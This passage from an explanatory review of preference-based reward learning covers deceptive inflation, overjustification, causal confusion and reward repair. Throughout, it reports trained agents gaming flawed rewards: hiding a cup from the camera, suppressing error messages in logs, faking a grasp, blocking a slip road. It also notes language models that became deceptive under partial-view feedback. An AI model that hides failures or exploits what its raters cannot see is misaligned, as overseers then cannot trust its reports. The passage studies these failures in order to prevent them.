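The trusting rater values hiding the cup at 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, one point more than putting it away. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this rater prefers the hidden cup 73% of the time, so training produces a robot that hides cups. This is deceptive inflation, because the rater overestimates the value of hiding the cup by 9 points. The suspicious rater prefers the robot that reopens the door. This is overjustification, because the robot gives up 2 points of real value to avoid being underestimated by 5. The preferred behaviour changes at p = 0.7, but simply putting the cup away is never the preferred behaviour.

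Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume unlimited comparisons, raters who choose according to their expectations, and a camera that always shows the same situation in the same way. If training favours a worse policy over the best one, the worse policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof doesn't establish how often training favours a worse policy, since a partial view may still be enough for raters to favour the best one.

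Another simulation used a software assistant whose rater could see only a log file. The assistant learned to suppress error messages when the rater was trusting, and could learn to produce long logs that the rater didn't want when the rater was suspicious.

In four cases where ordinary training failed, Lang and colleagues gave the training program an exact description of what the simulated rater saw and believed. The assistant then learned the best behaviour in three, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, it kept hiding errors. A successful installation looked the same to the rater whether or not the assistant had suppressed error messages, so the rater's comparisons couldn't show which was worse. With real people, a developer would first have to find out what each rater assumes about the parts they didn't see.

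### When the ratings are right but the reward model is wrong

Even if every rating is correct, a reward model can learn to reward something that merely accompanies success. This is called causal confusion. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied it using three simulated tasks: reaching for a target with a two-jointed arm, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm.

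A program that knew the true reward compared every pair among 324 recorded runs, which ranged from expert to random behaviour. The team trained a reward model on these 52,326 comparisons, tested it on 1,770 new pairs, and then used its scores to train an agent.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Agent's success with the learned reward | Agent's success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
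| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding recordings, the spoon almost always approached from in front of the face, so moving it closer to the mouth also moved it towards the back of the head. The reward model learned to reward this backward movement instead of closeness to the mouth. The two agree until the spoon reaches the mouth, but past that point the true reward falls while the learned reward keeps rising. The trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. The new test pairs couldn't reveal the mistake because they came from the same kind of run.

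The reaching arm folded up and spun very fast because speed was weakly correlated with reward in the recordings. In all three tasks, the reward model scored these agents above agents trained on the true reward, so the reinforcement learning had worked, but the reward it maximised was wrong.

Success at feeding rose from 5.7% with 780 comparisons to 43.7% with 7,140 and 60.3% with the full set, but more comparisons barely helped with scratching. On a running task, where the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the larger datasets produced a roughly correct reward model. Causal confusion therefore seems to be worse when success depends on several things at once.

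*CriticHack* (2026) found a similar problem in newer reward models that score robots from camera images and an instruction. It used one of them, Robometer, to train a robot to open a particular drawer. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the robot also opened the wrong drawer 10.9 points more often. Training on the simulator's own task-completion signal raised success without raising wrong-drawer openings. The effect appeared again with a second reward model and on a physical robot.

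Training can make an agent open the wrong drawer more often even if the reward model prefers the right one. Suppose the model gives 0.9 for opening the right drawer, 0.6 for the wrong one and 0.2 for barely moving, and these happen in 30%, 10% and 60% of attempts. The average score is 0.45. Opening either drawer scores above that, so training can make both more common. A developer who checked only that the model ranked successes first and that success was rising would miss the increase in wrong-drawer attempts. Scoring the different kinds of failure before training can give a warning, since it requires only runs by the initial policy.

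Accuracy on pairs is a poor warning sign for text, too. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) corrupted some of the labels used to train text reward models. The reward signal halved once between a sixth and a third of the labels were wrong, but accuracy on pairs hardly changed.

### Repairing a reward that someone has written

A developer who has a reward formula that is partly right may not need to learn a new one from scratch. In Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, the program keeps the formula and uses preferences to learn what to add or subtract:

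corrected reward = written reward + learned correction

In one task, self-driving cars join a motorway from a slip road. The written reward is the average speed of all vehicles, but the real goal is to shorten journeys. An agent trained on the written reward blocks the slip road, which stops other vehicles from joining and keeps the motorway traffic fast.

In each round, the program compares runs by the current agent with runs by a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human drivers. Suppose the written reward gives 10 points to a run that blocks the road and 7 to an ordinary merge, but the rater prefers the merge. The program could raise the score for merging or lower the score for blocking. It favours lowering the score for blocking, because raising the score for merging could teach the agent to copy a mediocre reference policy. It also discourages changes wherever the written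 reward already ranks runs as the rater does.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on this task and three others: setting pandemic restrictions, dosing insulin, and watering tomatoes in a small grid world. It matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch, and always outperformed the reference policy. In the tomato task, an agent whose reward was learned from scratch stayed on one tomato square even after 1,800 preferences. Runs that visited more tomatoes had always won their comparisons, so the reward model gave reward for standing on a tomato square, although only the first visit to each tomato counted.

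All the preferences came from a program that used the true reward and made some random errors. The pandemic task needed 6,241 comparisons per round. At the 5.4 minutes that BASALT judges took per comparison, each round would take about 560 hours of human work.

The simulated rater also has access to the true state of the environment, so appearances don't affect its judgments. In the tomato task, visiting a sprinkler makes all the tomatoes look watered when they aren't, and the written reward gives this a high score. The simulated rater marks such runs down. A person watching the same display might prefer them, and the corrected reward would then keep the mistake. The method can correct a bad reward formula, but it needs raters who can see what went wrong.

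The team compared whole episodes because the delivery-game experiments had shown that the sum of the rewards in a short clip is a poor guide to how people judge it. Comparing whole episodes makes credit assignment harder. A single choice covered between 100 and 1,920 steps of each run, and the team suspects that this caused the noise in its results. It used whole episodes except in the insulin task, where it had to cut each episode into three parts to fit them into memory.

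Less accurate ratings could make this worse. In the tomato task, performance dropped when the team made the simulated rater half as sensitive to differences between runs. With that change, the rater's accuracy on a pair it had judged correctly 90% of the time fell to 75%.

### Better views and more information

A second camera is an obvious remedy for a false grasp. In the cupboard example, one camera behind the toaster would be enough, because a cup out of sight could then only be in the cupboard. The rater would therefore value putting it away at the correct 8 points. But the new camera would not show other hiding places.

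OpenAI's white lines show that making an existing view easier to read can also work. None of these experiments compared one camera with several, so they don't show how much an extra view improves ratings or how much time it adds for raters.

Simulators and sensors can also supply facts that are hard to see, such as whether the fingers are touching the object. Tien and colleagues tested this in another version of the feeding task. When the reward model received data about the food, the trained robot succeeded in 97.3% of attempts. Without those data, the robot brought the spoon to the person's mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded in only 4.0%. Only the reward model needed the data, since a robot trained on the true reward succeeded in 99.0% of attempts without observing the food.

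Useful information can also be too hard for the reward model to extract. In the scratching task, the model had all the measurements it needed to work out whether the robot had scratched the itch, but the agent still failed. Performance improved greatly when the team added a single signal that directly showed whether the itch had been scratched. Removing irrelevant measurements, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching arm's performance. This didn't help with feeding, where the model had misused a relevant measurement.

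Giving the reward model facts that the rater lacks can also make it reward the wrong outcomes. If its input includes the cup's real location, the trusting rater's choices can teach it that a cup behind the toaster is valuable. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) therefore suggests training the reward model only on what the rater saw. In theory, this could help it score behaviour correctly when it later receives fuller information. Where possible, developers could also show the rater the sensor readings to help prevent the mistake.

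### Fresh ratings as the agent changes

New ratings should help when training leads an agent into situations missing from the reward model's training data. A person who saw the spoon pass behind someone's head would presumably rate that behaviour lower. Christiano and colleagues needed new human choices to stop a *Pong* agent from repeating the same rally, and two rounds of marking improved DeepMind's tower-building agent.

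Tien and colleagues found that fresh ratings aren't always enough. In each round after initial training, they compared ten runs by the latest agent with one another and with the older runs, then continued training both the reward model and the agent. After 50 rounds, the reward model was very accurate on test pairs, but the agent still performed poorly. Perhaps the many old comparisons outweighed the new ones, or the agent began making new mistakes as quickly as the ratings corrected old ones.

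They also tried penalising the agent for straying from the recorded behaviour, much as developers do with language models. This made performance worse, apparently because the agent could exploit errors in the network that calculated the penalty.

New ratings can't correct an error the rater can't see. In OpenAI's method, people kept making new choices throughout training, and the hand still learned the false grasp. A rater who mistakes it for a real grasp once will probably do so again, and each such choice strengthens the error.

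### New conditions and longer training

Changing the conditions can separate the real goal from features that accompanied it. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on images of a simulated robot arm that had to handle the larger of two cubes. Within each task, the larger cube was always the same colour. The team then swapped the colours and checked how often the models still preferred the run in which the arm handled the larger cube.

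| Training | Pick up | Push | Place | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task at a time | 16.7% | 61.0% | 46.0% | 5.3% |
| All four tasks together | 53.3% | 86.7% | 83.3% | 58.7% |
| All four tasks, with reasons | 96.0% | 100% | 100% | 98.0% |

Before the swap, the models in the first row were right in 83.3% of picking pairs and at least 98% of the others. Guessing would give 50%, so the 5.3% for pulling means the model almost always chose by colour.

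Training on all four tasks helped because the larger cube was red in two of them and blue in the other two, so colour alone did not identify the larger cube across the tasks. Developers can do the same with real robots by varying the objects, backgrounds and starting positions before they collect ratings, but they have to guess which features might mislead the model.

In the last row, each preference comes with a reason, such as "the cube is larger". The program represents the run and the sentence as vectors, splits the run's vector into a part that points in the same direction as the sentence and a part that doesn't, and trains the model to explain the preference using only the first part. Not every preference needs a reason. In a version that used measurements instead of images, accuracy on picking after the swap was 78.3% with reasons for a quarter of the pairs, compared with 54.0% for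 a model trained on that task without reasons.

These reasons came from a program and were always correct. People's explanations may be less dependable. When Wu secretly swapped people's choices between texts, the participants failed to notice 91% of the time. The robot could also say what it is unsure about. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot names a feature it has misunderstood, such as a person or a laptop, and asks for demonstrations that take it into account.

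As well as testing the reward model, developers need to test the agent in new conditions. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a game in which the coin is always on the right during training. An agent can learn to run right instead of learning to get the coin, even when the reward is correct, because both goals earn the same points. Moving the coin shows which goal the agent learned.

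Good behaviour can also disappear with more training under the same conditions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used their repaired rewards to train new agents from different random starting points, and trained them for longer than during the repair. Performance stayed the same or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks. In the insulin task, the new agents did well at first but eventually got worse. The reward had been good enough for the original amount of training, but further optimisation exposed its remaining errors. The team recommends training new agents for the same number of steps as during the repair. That is sensible for a fixed project, but it helps little if a developer wants an agent to keep learning in use.

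### Text answers that look right

A chatbot's wrong answer can win a comparison because it sounds confident or looks thorough. The lawyers who favoured longer documents may have relied on a similar shortcut. Raters may also see only part of the work. Lang and colleagues point out that people rate ChatGPT's answers without seeing the web pages it has read. They also cite research from 2024 in which language models became deceptive after training on feedback from people who had a partial view or limited time.

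*RLHS* (2025), which studies feedback on chatbot conversations, argues that problems arise when raters are uncertain about what is happening, what will happen next, or both. The false grasp is an example of the first. Raters face the second when a clip ends just before a glass falls, or when they rate travel advice before following it. Waiting for the result helps in both these cases, but it doesn't help when the camera doesn't show the result.

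The likeness has limits. Given enough time, a rater can often check a text's claims elsewhere, but can't move the camera after a recording is made. But a chatbot's reply can also give reasons to believe it, such as a false claim that the chatbot checked its sources, whereas the simulated hand could only change how the scene looked. A household agent that talks could do both, though Lang and colleagues exclude agents that report on their own actions from their analysis.

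Physical claims are often easier to test than claims in text. A developer can check whether a hand is really holding an object by having it lift the object and move it to one side. Most claims in a long legal answer have no such quick test.
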